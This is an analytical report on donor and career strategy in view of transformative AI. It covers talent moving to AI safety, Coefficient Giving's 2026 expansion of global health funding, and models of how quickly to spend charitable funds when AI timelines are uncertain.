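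Losing people to AI also does more harm to a small cause than to a large one. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most serious risks from AI, compared with millions on conventional social problems. If another 3,000 people joined AI safety and all of them came from health care, most hospitals would not be noticeably affected. Far smaller losses would affect animal advocacy. Its $300 million would pay for 3,000 people at an average cost of $100,000 per job, so losing 300 to AI would remove a tenth of the workforce, and perhaps a much larger share of its leadership.

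### Should experienced people stay in their field?

Someone who has spent ten years choosing health grants knows which charities get results and which officials return calls. She would lose most of this advantage if she moved to AI safety. People who stay in their field for this reason often cite comparative advantage, the principle that people should divide work according to what each gives up by doing one job instead of another. Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities similarly said that donors and workers should consider what they are good at.

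Suppose an experienced grantmaker does 100 units of good a year in health and would do 60 in AI safety, while a newcomer would do 20 in health and 40 in AI safety. The grantmaker is better at both jobs, but she should stay in health and the newcomer should work on AI safety. Together they do 140 units of good a year, compared with 80 if they swap.

Now suppose they both conclude that transformative AI is coming soon, which makes AI safety work three times as valuable. She would do 180 units of good there and the newcomer 120. If there is only one vacancy in AI safety, the newcomer should still take it, since together they would do 220 units of good, compared with 200 if she took it. But if there is room for both, they should both go, since together they would do 300.

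Comparative advantage can therefore help people divide a limited number of jobs, but it can't show that they should stay in their field. Anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years should reconsider their field, including whether experience in it will still be worth much afterwards. Coefficient reports having more projects than people, which suggests that AI safety has room for more workers. Some AI safety recruiters describe the situation as an emergency, and one mentions two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes are weak evidence of how well people who switch do on average, and recruiters see more of those who did well than of those who achieved nothing.

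New money for health can change the answer again. If the grantmaker's budget grows enough to make her work in health worth 200 units, she should stay there, because she and the newcomer then do 320 units of good in total, compared with 300 if both work on AI. So when donors move money into global health, more good is lost if experienced grantmakers leave.

People who move to AI may be going where they can do the most good. 80,000 Hours argues that few people work on AI's most serious dangers, that these could include human extinction, and that governments are only now forming laws and norms for AI. Someone who accepts this and has the right skills has a strong reason to move, and her old employer can probably replace her if her job was junior. Even 80,000 Hours does not think everyone should work on AI, and it tells people to consider their own situation and fit.

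Alternatively, a cause may lose people whom later money cannot replace. Someone who leaves global health in 2026 may be the person a new donor needs in 2028, when Anthropic's founders can sell their shares. The donor can offer a high salary, but still needs to know which programmes to fund, as GiveWell found when it had almost no contacts in HIV work. Coefficient says that money received today is worth more to organisations than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. An experienced manager is likewise worth more if she stays for those two years, because she can train the people hired with the new money.

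Some people who choose AI work probably weaken other causes by doing so, while others make little difference. If a graduate takes an entry-level job in AI instead of one in animal welfare, animal welfare loses little, because other people want that job. It loses much more when the head of a small animal charity leaves for AI, so that person should need a much stronger case for moving.

A clinic director whose operations manager is considering a move to AI safety can use her last few rounds of hiring to judge how hard he would be to replace. If five good candidates applied for the job, she can support his move. If the job stayed empty for a year, she should find out what it would take to keep him, and have him start training a successor whether or not he stays.

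## Should donors spend before transformative AI or save until after it?

The clinic director's donors could pay for treatment this year, or invest the money and give a larger sum once transformative AI has arrived. Coefficient Giving made the largest recent decision of this kind in July 2026, when it chose to spend much more on global health straight away, though AI's effect on the world was only its second reason.

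### A billion dollars and a lower bar

Coefficient Giving originally budgeted $175 million for GiveWell's recommended health programmes in 2026 (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later, it raised the budget to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to those programmes over the previous decade. It described the increase as a one-off surge.

It also halved its funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. 1x is the good done by giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, so each dollar of a 1,000x grant must do as much good as giving that person $1,000. A health programme now has to save a year of healthy life for $100, up from about $50 under the old bar.

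The multiples are large because an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. If doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone living on $50,000. Coefficient Giving once used 100x as its minimum because it could always do that well by giving cash to poor people.

A foundation can also use the bar to decide whether to spend or save. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, describe an ideal version of the method. A foundation would list every grant it could make over the next 50 years, rank them by the good each dollar does, allowing for investment returns, and fund them in order until its money ran out. The last grant it could afford would set the bar. The foundation should save its money rather than fund anything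 below the bar, because the money will do more good later. If the foundation becomes richer, it can fund more grants on the list, so the bar falls.

GiveWell uses a different cost-effectiveness benchmark from Coefficient's. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it estimates may allow about $90 million in additional grants this year. Coefficient's new bar is equivalent to roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. Without more money, GiveWell would have rejected grants that were better than the weakest ones Coefficient was about to accept, so Coefficient could do more good by giving GiveWell some of its budget.

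The conversion is rough. When researchers from Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed a sample of Coefficient's grants in 2025, Coefficient's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient says nobody should take such figures literally.

A month after the announcement, GiveWell made its largest grant ever, giving the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for 92 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Lewars, 2026, *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*). GiveWell's model predicts that the nets will prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per life saved.

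### Spending before other donors arrive

Coefficient's main reason for spending faster is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years. It expects some to come from Good Ventures, its founders' foundation, and some from new donors. If other donors will soon fund many of the best programmes, a dollar does more good if it is spent before then.

Suppose donors will spend $10 million on malaria in one country this year and $40 million next year, and each doubling of a year's budget saves another 1,000 lives. Another donor has $10 million to add. Giving it this year would double the budget and save 1,000 lives, while giving it next year would raise the budget by only a quarter and save about 320.

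Donors as a group do the most good if they spread their effective spending over the years, so that the best opportunities get funded each year. Coefficient calls this smoothing. Donors who have cash now, such as Good Ventures, should therefore spend before those who don't, such as the many Anthropic shareholders who can't sell their shares until 2027.

Donating early also gives charities time to grow before larger budgets arrive. GiveWell has expanded its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years and hopes eventually to direct several billion dollars a year.

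Both arguments would apply equally if the new donors had made their fortunes in oil, because AI is relevant only as the source of their wealth.

### The fixed-pot argument

Coefficient Giving called the effects AI might have on the world a secondary factor. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for aid. They conclude that anyone with a fixed amount of money for global health should spend it sooner.

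For example, a foundation might have $100 million for clinics and plan to spend $10 million a year. If AI ends the need for the clinics after six years, the remaining $40 million will never have paid for any treatment. The foundation could have used all of the money in five years by spending twice as fast. Each extra dollar would have achieved less because of diminishing returns, but still more than it did unspent.

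The argument assumes that the foundation's health budget is fixed, so it covers only when to spend that money, not whether some of it should go to AI safety instead.

The argument also assumes that AI will reduce the need, but AI could increase it. Coefficient Giving is offering $10 million to $30 million for work on this possibility and on other ways AI could change global health. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that companies might move factories back to rich countries and automate the call centre and software work that poorer countries now sell abroad. Governments in poorer countries would then collect less tax, and their health systems would suffer. Even explosive growth would not guarantee that the poor received a share. If the need grows, the money donors have saved could be very valuable.

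Timelines can also affect what a donor funds. In 2022, Tristan Cook argued that donors who focus on people and animals alive today should take AI forecasts into account and spend somewhat more on things that help quickly. Suppose $1 million of pain relief does 5 units of good this year and nothing afterwards, while $1 million of schooling does 2 units a year for ten years. Schooling would normally do four times as much good. But if AI ends the benefits of schooling after two years, schooling does only 4 units of good, less than pain relief.

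Coefficient gave one more reason for its decision. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient now defers more to that wish.

### If the new money never comes

Coefficient Giving says it is quite possible that the money it expects won't appear. In September, it judged that future funding was as likely to be low or zero as to be much larger than it anticipated. Berger, its chief executive, told Smith he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors will decide separately.

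Something similar has happened before. Open Philanthropy (2021), which has since changed its name, raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $100 million to $300 million, partly because it expected its own assets and other people's giving to grow. It planned to give $500 million in 2022. Then the stock market fell, Open Philanthropy's assets lost about 40% of their value, and it gave $350 million instead. In 2023, it committed $300 million over three years, returning its support to $100 million a year.

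Berger thought that announcing the $500 million had led some other donors to hold off on giving, and he felt partly responsible for the funding gap GiveWell then faced.

In the malaria example, giving the donor's whole $10 million now saves about 245 more lives than splitting it evenly between the two years if the $40 million arrives next year, but about 170 fewer if next year's budget stays at $10 million. She should therefore give everything now only if she is at least 41% confident that the larger budget will come. If next year's budget instead falls to $5 million, giving everything now saves 585 fewer lives than the even split, so her decision also depends heavily on how likely such a cut is.

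Fairless (2026), in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, thinks growth will most likely be much smaller than people hope. He finds the current situation eerily similar to the period when effective altruists were planning how to spend Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He worries most that charities will hire people for money that never comes and then have to lay them off. He advises them to keep planning for growth but to choose steps they can reverse. The clinic director, for example, could rent rooms instead of building them, and open in one new district before promising the ministry five.

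Donors may be adding to the pressure. Nick Laing, replying to Fairless, said donors had asked him three times in six months about taking about an extra $3 million to $5 million right away. He also doubted that even GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, could grow as fast as some expected, since it had never spent more than $250 million in a year. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly answered that it could now use about $1 billion over the next 12 months. That would still be a small part of the sums people are predicting.

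Another objection is that Coefficient and GiveWell are now exposed to the same risk. GiveWell's donors used to be more independent of each other, but most of its budget now depends on one foundation's expectations about volatile assets. Coefficient wants global health to depend less on any single funder, including itself, but its surge has had the opposite effect for now.

### The case for saving

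In *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* (2019), Milan Griffes argued that donors should invest now and give later. He assumed that AI would transform the economy over years, that publicly traded companies would lead this change, and that their shareholders would collect much of the profit. An altruist who owned those shares could then give far more than she could today. He thought a fund that tracked the whole stock market might do about as well, because the gains could spread through the economy.

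A reader named Richard replied that Griffes's argument relied on an unstated premise that donors would still have time to use the money. Under one definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. An investor might double their money in those four years but have only one or two years left to spend it on AI safety. Griffes acknowledged this gap in his argument. In February 2021 he added that he now felt confident he could use the gains well enough to make up for the delay.

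The investment half of his argument has held up well so far. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, was at about 8,000 in mid-2019. It was near 22,800 on the morning of 25 November 2026, even after a steep fall, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stock Market Today*. But Richard's objection has held up too. Somebody who followed the advice has nearly three times as much money but, if the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, perhaps a year left to influence how AI is built. Coefficient already finds that staff time limits its AI safety grants more than money does.

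Others objected that investors already know AI could be profitable, so share prices should reflect it. Griffes suspected that the market was underestimating AI, but he also thought ordinary market returns would justify saving. Another reply was that AI safety was as neglected as AI shares. An early investor might come to own a larger share of the world economy but provide a smaller share of AI safety funding, because so many other people would have started to care about it.

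ScienceMon (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* ScienceMon is a biologist in their thirties who has pledged to give regularly but has neither the skills nor the conviction to work on AI safety. They argue for giving generously to global health now because if superintelligence goes horribly, they will not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very much.

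Caleb Maresca answered that AI could instead do almost all work more cheaply than people, so that wages collapsed and wealth depended mostly on what people already owned. Billions of people might then need help, while savers would earn high returns. Animals might also need help, even if the future went well for humans.

Cook replied that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence. He thinks the most likely outcome is that humans lose control or die out, and he expects most good outcomes to be too strange for ordinary ownership to continue. Jackson Wagner, another participant, thought Maresca was describing one specific future that might not be especially likely. He saw more use for money *during* the transition, when donors will know better what matters and people can still change the outcome. By then, everyone else will also have more money and will have noticed that AI is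 important.

For a health donor, the best reason to save may be that AI could make each dollar go further, for example by helping develop a one-dose cure for HIV. But a very cheap cure would attract other funders, including governments that now struggle to pay for treatment. Savings would be most useful for work that stays expensive, such as running trials in poor countries and getting the cure to remote villages.

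A more radical proposal is for a foundation to buy shares on behalf of the world's poorest people, who own almost none and so could miss out on the growth AI brings. But they would have to live long enough for the shares to make them rich, and the same money could buy them bed nets to protect them from malaria now.

### Saving in AI shares

In autumn 2026, the shares that such a plan relies on became much less attractive. On 5 November, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The chipmaker Nvidia dropped 9% that day and its rival AMD 15% (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.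 They also doubted that some companies could keep borrowing, or would earn enough from what they had built.

Anthropic's value has been just as hard to predict. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* describes shareholders suggesting a valuation of $2 trillion in mid-August and expectations of about $1.3 trillion before the listing, a drop of 35%. The shares gained 17% on their first day and lost 8.5% on their second, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that they traded at $87.28 at one point on the second day. Ten days later they reached $99, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). A charity that had to sell shares at $87.28 to pay its nurses could have received 13% more by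 waiting those ten days.

People who expected fast progress in AI could be right and still lose money. On the day of the big sell-off, METR published its finding that Anthropic's research had sped up, and five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Share prices also depend on interest rates, elections, competition and whether governments let companies keep their profits.

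Whether AI shares are a sensible place for savings depends on what the donor wants to fund. A donor saving for AI safety can use them as a hedge. If AI advances faster than expected, the danger grows and the shares probably rise, which gives her more money when she most needs it. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. The hedge fails if shares fall while the danger keeps growing. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies just as the case for it became stronger.

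AI shares are usually a poor hedge for a health donor. If AI succeeds and makes everyone richer, she will have much more money, but fewer patients will need it. If AI disappoints, she will have less to give to patients who still need help. The shares would help her most in the scenario that worries Maresca, where AI enriches its owners and leaves everyone else behind.

### Four ways it could turn out

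The table compares the choices for a donor who cares only about global poverty. "Soon" means within about five years, and "late" means decades from now.

| What happens | Best policy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes soon and poverty ends | Spend now | Savings outlast the need for them |
| AI comes soon and poverty continues | Save some | Later money may buy better treatments and reach people whom AI has put out of work |
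| AI comes late and poverty ends | Spend steadily, and finish before poverty does | Patients need help for decades first |
| AI comes late and poverty continues | Spend steadily, and keep enough for later years | The need outlasts any rush of spending |

Saving until after transformative AI does more good than spending now only if AI comes soon, poverty continues afterward, and the money is still worth something and under the donor's control. Suppose AI does come soon, and a saved dollar will do three times as much good as a dollar spent today if poverty continues, but none if poverty ends. Saving then does more good on average only if poverty has more than a one in three chance of continuing. If there is also an even chance that AI comes late, and a dollar saved that long does half as much good as one spent today, the chance that poverty survives an early AI must be more than one in two.

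A donor who is open to any cause has a stronger case for saving, because if poverty ended, she could still spend the money on helping animals or on a cause nobody has thought of yet.

### Large foundations and small donors

A large foundation can't spend everything this year without lowering its returns, because its own grants use up the best opportunities. In Berger and Favaloro's examples, a bed-net charity's first $10 million might rate 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, since the charity can move to a new area with only slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might drop from 2,000x to 500x, because there aren't enough qualified scientists to hire. A foundation that wants to spend quickly will therefore put most of its extra money into delivering things that already work, which is partly why Coefficient chose GiveWell.

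Even a foundation that spends quickly can have most of its money left after a few years. Good Ventures once budgeted 5% a year, according to its *Giving Now vs. Later*, and the suggested rate under a rough 2022 model was 8% to 10% of the remaining health money each year. If a foundation spends 9% a year and earns 7% on the rest, it will still have about 92% of its money after three years. If transformative AI arrives by then, the foundation will have that money whether or not it meant to save, so it needs a plan for using it during the transition.

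A foundation can also do things that ScienceMon can't, such as starting new organisations, paying for policy work and hiring people to study AI. Someone giving $5,000 a year mostly has to choose among existing charities. Wagner had said that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder convinced that AI is imminent to pour money into quick relief instead of trying to influence what is coming. When ScienceMon said the remark had felt like a scolding, Wagner explained that he had meant very large donors, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable.

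The small donor doesn't need to spread her giving evenly over time, because $5,000 is too little to change how much good the next dollar does. She only needs to compare this year's opportunities with next year's. GiveWell has lowered its threshold, so its weakest grant does a quarter less good per dollar than before, though most of its grants are well above the threshold. Coefficient thinks the case for giving to GiveWell now rather than in a year is still strong, because the money helps charities prepare for larger budgets.

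Donors still have some reason to keep a reserve. If the expected wealth arrives, GiveWell might lower its threshold again, perhaps to 5. If it doesn't, the threshold could return to 8, and a donor who had waited would do a third more good than at 6. Something similar happened in 2022, when Berger guessed that GiveWell's marginal grants were about 20% better than the year before. He and his wife had saved money in a donor-advised fund for an exceptional opportunity, and they planned to give half of it that year. Such a reserve works best in cash or safe bonds, since AI shares would probably fall when other people's donations did.

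A small donor, unlike a foundation, may also need her savings to live on if she loses her job to AI. She could keep enough to cover a few years of expenses and still give from her income while she is working.

If she wants to help people before AI arrives, she should also ask when a charity will spend her gift. Lewars points out that the $276 million grant changes when the Against Malaria Foundation will use the next donation, though it doesn't mean the foundation has all the money it can use. Handing out the 92 million nets will take three years, so some families will not hang theirs up until 2029.

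## What do mathematical models say about spending when the date is unknown?

The clinic director's donors don't know in which year AI would make their savings useless, only how likely it is in each year, so they can't plan to spend the last dollar just before then. They may leave money unspent if AI comes early, or run out too soon if it comes late. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best compromise. The small example below, original to this report, shows what such calculations depend on.

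### A budget for two periods

A donor with a budget of 1 spends a share *x* in the first period and saves the rest, which grows by *r* before the second. Spending has square-root returns, so four times as much money does twice as much good. Transformative AI arrives between the periods with probability *p*. If it arrives, a given sum spent afterward does *v* times as much good as it otherwise would.

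On average, later money does A = 1 − p + pv times its usual good, so the total the donor can expect is

√x + A√((1 + r)(1 − x))

She should move money into the first period until one more dollar would do equal good in either:

1/(2√x) = A√(1 + r)/(2√(1 − x))

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives (1 − x)/x = A²(1 + r), so the best share to spend first is

x = 1/(1 + (1 − p + pv)²(1 + r))

With *r* = 5%, the best shares are:

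| Chance that AI arrives | Money useless afterwards (v = 0) | No difference (v = 1) | Money does twice as much good (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

A 50% chance of AI can justify spending 79% of the budget immediately or only 30% of it, depending on how much money can achieve after the transition. This second factor determines whether the donor should speed up or slow down, and the probability of AI determines by how much. An argument for fast spending is therefore incomplete if it relies only on AI coming soon.

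The share a donor should spend here depends only on the average of *v*. A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to make her savings useless or to double the good they do should spend 49%, the same as if AI were not coming.

### Patient philanthropy

Much of the theory of saving in order to give comes from work on patient philanthropy. Its supporters argue that a donor who cares about people in the future as much as people today may do more good by investing for decades or even centuries. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, gives the standard formula for the share of a fund that a lone donor should spend each year:

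α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ

Here *r* is the investment return, and δ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the donor gives less weight to later good. γ measures how fast returns to spending diminish, and is 0.5 for the square-root returns above and 1 if each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good.

When γ is 1, the formula reduces to α = δ, so a donor with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% of the fund a year regardless of investment returns. If the good done instead grows with the square root of spending, and the fund earns 5% a year, the same discount rate gives an α of −3%. There is then no best plan, because spending more slowly always does more good, but never spending does no good at all.

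Trammell's paper keeps the discount rate constant and is not about AI. But a constant yearly chance that savings will become useless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If that chance is 10%, the donor who was spending 1% a year should spend 11%.

Most of the paper is about two donors who fund the same cause, one more patient than the other. The patient donor spends nothing until the impatient one has run out of money. The impatient donor knows this and spends even faster, since the patient donor will fund the later years. If both have equal funds, γ is 1, and their discount rates are 5% and 1%, Trammell's formulas imply that the patient donor waits about 24 years. If the patient donor has only a tenth of the total money, he waits about 61 years. Adding a 10% yearly chance that AI makes all remaining money useless cuts the 24-year wait to less than five years.

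The donors could also cooperate in ways that leave both better off. Trammell focuses on the outcome without cooperation because it is the only one that matches how they would behave over any long but finite period. He also finds that a legal minimum on yearly spending, such as the 5% that American foundations must pay out, can harm a small patient donor almost as much as losing the whole fund, because most of the money is spent before the years the donor was saving it for.

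Donors differ in patience. In a survey of effective altruists that Trammell cites, 44% of the 377 respondents gave no less weight to good done later, while 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year.

Waiting that long is harder to defend for global health. One critic of Trammell's view calculated that $1 million could save about 285 lives today. Invested at 7% for a century, it would grow to $868 million but might save only 96, because by then saving a life in today's poor countries could cost as much as it now does in rich ones. Trammell replied that some countries might still be poor. He gave the example of a country that will otherwise stagnate for 200 years. Spending $1 million there now has a 1% chance of starting rapid growth, and spending the larger sum in a century has a 4% chance. The early gift brings an average of 2 extra years of prosperity (1% of 200), and the late one brings 4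 (4% of the remaining 100). Trammell thought donors should save somewhat more than they do now, but not that they should stop funding health care.

His example works only if the world changes slowly for two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with any of the AI forecasts that worry the clinic director. If she expects transformative AI within decades, the patient donor's usual reason for waiting is much weaker.

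The essay *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, spend rather than save for now. It leans slightly more towards saving for the urgent ones. They expect the decisive years to come soon, so they may want to have money ready for them.

### Spreading a fund over an uncertain number of years

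In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers how much to give each year before a "singularity" after which his money would no longer matter. He had put money from a job at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund and now earned very little.

One donor would give equal amounts every year if he knew the date of the singularity, because he isn't sure whether the effects of early gifts, which can build on each other, outweigh the better information he will have for later ones. He would give 20% of the fund's starting value each year if it had to last five years, and 10% if it had to last ten. If both dates are equally likely, he splits the fund in half and follows one plan with each half. He then gives 15% of the original fund a year for five years and, if the singularity hasn't come, 5% a year for five more.

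The same method works for any forecast. If p(t) is the chance that the fund has to last exactly *t* years, the share of the starting fund to give in year *T* is

the sum of p(t)/t over every t from T onwards

With a median forecast of seven years until a singularity, Dickens found that he should start by giving about 20% of the fund a year and then give less. He recommends recalculating before each gift, because each year without a singularity changes the forecast.

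Very early dates contribute most to the sum. A 35% chance that the fund has to last only one year adds 35% of the fund to the first year's giving, while a 35% chance that it has to last 20 years adds less than 2%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If money stopped mattering at that point, a donor who believed them would give away more than a third of her fund in 2027. One of the two probability curves that Dickens tried in May 2026 put the chance of a singularity within three years at zero, which those forecasters would now reject.

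The method leaves out investment returns. A reader called this a serious omission, because some AI funds had done so well that the reader thought it reasonable to expect 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that he normally assumes 5% after inflation, which would change the results little. He argued that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards, and that other investors can see a good record too. The fall in AI shares that autumn shows the danger of planning around 50%, though it doesn't settle the question.

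An older model by Dickens gave much lower spending rates. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If they have funded too little research when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity survives and they can enjoy spending the money that is left.

With a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, spending under the best plan peaked at about 3% of capital a year. If the median arrival date were a century away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if it were ten years away, they should spend just 5% a year in the first decade, and 1% to 2% after that if AGI still hadn't arrived.

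Those low rates come partly from the value the model places on leftover money. In an earlier draft, only survival had value, and the best plans involved spending much more, in some cases the whole budget. A reader preferred that draft, arguing that a little extra money after AGI matters far less than whether anybody is alive to spend it. Dickens had added the value of leftover money to test whether early AI dates still favoured faster spending when money had other uses, and they did. But 5% is not a ceiling for anyone who cares only about preventing extinction. Donors in the model can also turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they lose less by waiting than real donors would.

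### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the most detailed model of AI safety spending. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research covers technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the funder's say over how companies build AI, for example through personal contacts or laws.

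Three equations describe how the funder's money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) change over time. With Cook's own guesses for the constants, and money in millions of dollars, they are:

dM/dt = rM − a − b

dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. Spending has steeply diminishing returns, with exponents of 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's research budget adds only 23% to that year's new research, and doubling the influence budget adds 15% to new influence. Research loses 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated. Influence fades much faster, and half of it is gone in under three years, though existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor *c(t)* falls as other groups compete for the attention of AI companies. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much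 influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

In this formula a large stock of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t* is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The constants *l* and S₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. A little preparation barely helps, the next part helps a great deal, and once success is likely, more adds little. The funder then chooses *a* and *b* in every year to maximise

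U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

where *p(t)* is the forecast of AGI's arrival and the last factor allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. No formula gives the answer, so a computer searches for the best path. Its search can miss the best one.

Cook and Corlouer reported average yearly spending for 2022 to 2030 as a share of the funder's capital. Ranges appear below where their article gives different figures in different places.

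| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6% to 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% to 9% |

"The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work" concludes that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimates that the AI safety community was spending at most 3%. It also recommends dividing the money about equally between research and influence in the early years.

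An early AGI date always raises the best spending rate, but the difficulty of AI safety can raise or lower it. If safety is hard, the funder starts on the flat bottom of the success curve, where extra preparation barely helps. A funder with decades to spare can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but there is no time to do this if AGI is likely by 2030.

Budget size matters for a similar reason. With ten times as much money, the funder should spend a much larger share of it early on, and the chance of success roughly doubles. With half as much money, success is about 30% less likely. Faster investment growth also raises the best spending rate in this model, whereas in Trammell's formula it would lower the rate when returns diminish this steeply.

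Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by a relative 1.6% to 39%, depending on the case. The article is again inconsistent, giving the gain for a 2040 median and medium difficulty as about 15% in one place and 30% in another.

Cook later ran the model with a range of values for nearly every input instead of a single guess. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures are a better guide for someone unsure of the inputs than the 35%, which applies only if AGI is near and safety is hard.

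### A warning shortly before AGI

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn that AGI is close and can spend some of their savings on last-minute work, though their main results assume no alarm. An alarm might come when a leading company has built AGI but holds it back over safety concerns while a less careful rival catches up.

With one, spending 10% of the money in the final six months raised the discounted chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% in the final year raised it by 56%. The best plan spent slightly faster beforehand, though one might expect funders to save more for such a moment.

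Trammell found an error in this part. The model gives research spending an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, to represent worse returns in a crisis. But whether a lower exponent makes returns worse depends on the unit of money, which should make no difference. If spending is $500 million a year and is counted in millions, 500^0.3 is about 6.45 and 500^0.05 is about 1.4, so the money is about a fifth as effective after the alarm. If the same spending is counted in billions, the results are 0.81 and 0.97, so the money is more effective after the alarm.

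Cook replied that the error did not affect the main results, because they include no alarm, and that with money measured in millions it would not turn worse returns into better ones. He planned to use one exponent throughout and multiply the result by a fixed factor after the alarm. He has since written that he has not calculated the corrected results. Until somebody does, the 36% and 56% are poor evidence for keeping a reserve.

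Cook gave a similar warning in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, where he modelled his advice that health and animal donors shift some money from slow projects, such as schooling, to fast ones, such as pain relief. In his example, the best fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. Moving the median date for AGI from 2040 to 2030 shifted money towards fast projects. He also assumed a 50% chance that donors would get a year's notice, during which they would spend everything on fast projects, and suggested that they prepare for this in advance. Charities can't spend a foundation's entire fortune on pain relief within a year unless someone has already built the means to deliver it.

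### Can one funder stand for everyone?

Trammell thought the general approach was right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to predict what others will do and how they will respond to her choices. This makes the problem a game, which is much harder to solve. He also thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

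Cook replied that people who fund AI safety mostly want the same thing, so treating them as a single funder was accurate enough. That was more plausible in 2022, when most of the money came from two fortunes, than it is today, when thousands of AI company employees have shares to give away. Those employees differ in patience and in what they think matters. Trammell's two-donor game suggests that a donor who expects them to give a great deal in 2028 should spend before then, even if a single funder with everyone's money would save.

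*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) predicts that a large wave of new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and argues that individuals and small grantmakers should give quickly to neglected projects that the largest funders will not start. In a reply to Dickens, Peter McCluskey likewise said that expecting others to give more later had greatly affected his own donations.

A second model in the same article also gave a strange result. In this model, the funder holds capacity, including skills and trust, and can let it grow or use it up in a burst of urgent work that soon loses its value. In every case, the heaviest burst came *after* the most likely year of AGI. A reader asked whether this showed that the model was wrong.

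Suppose capacity grows by 20% a year and, after the most likely date for AGI has passed, the chance of it arriving in a given year falls by 5% annually. Waiting another year then gives a funder more capacity to use in scenarios that are only slightly less likely. This result depends on capacity continuing to grow at that rate and on the forecast having a long tail of late dates. A movement that stopped growing would not have this reason to wait. An organisation that planned its greatest effort for after the most likely date would also be badly prepared if AGI arrived then.

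The remaining doubts are about the model's inputs and what it leaves out. It has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model excludes outside researchers' work unless the user adds it indirectly. No amount of influence can delay AGI in the model, and returns diminish smoothly without ever turning negative. One reader, however, suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for example by giving effective altruists a reputation for wasting money. Others thought funders might already have paid for everything worth funding.

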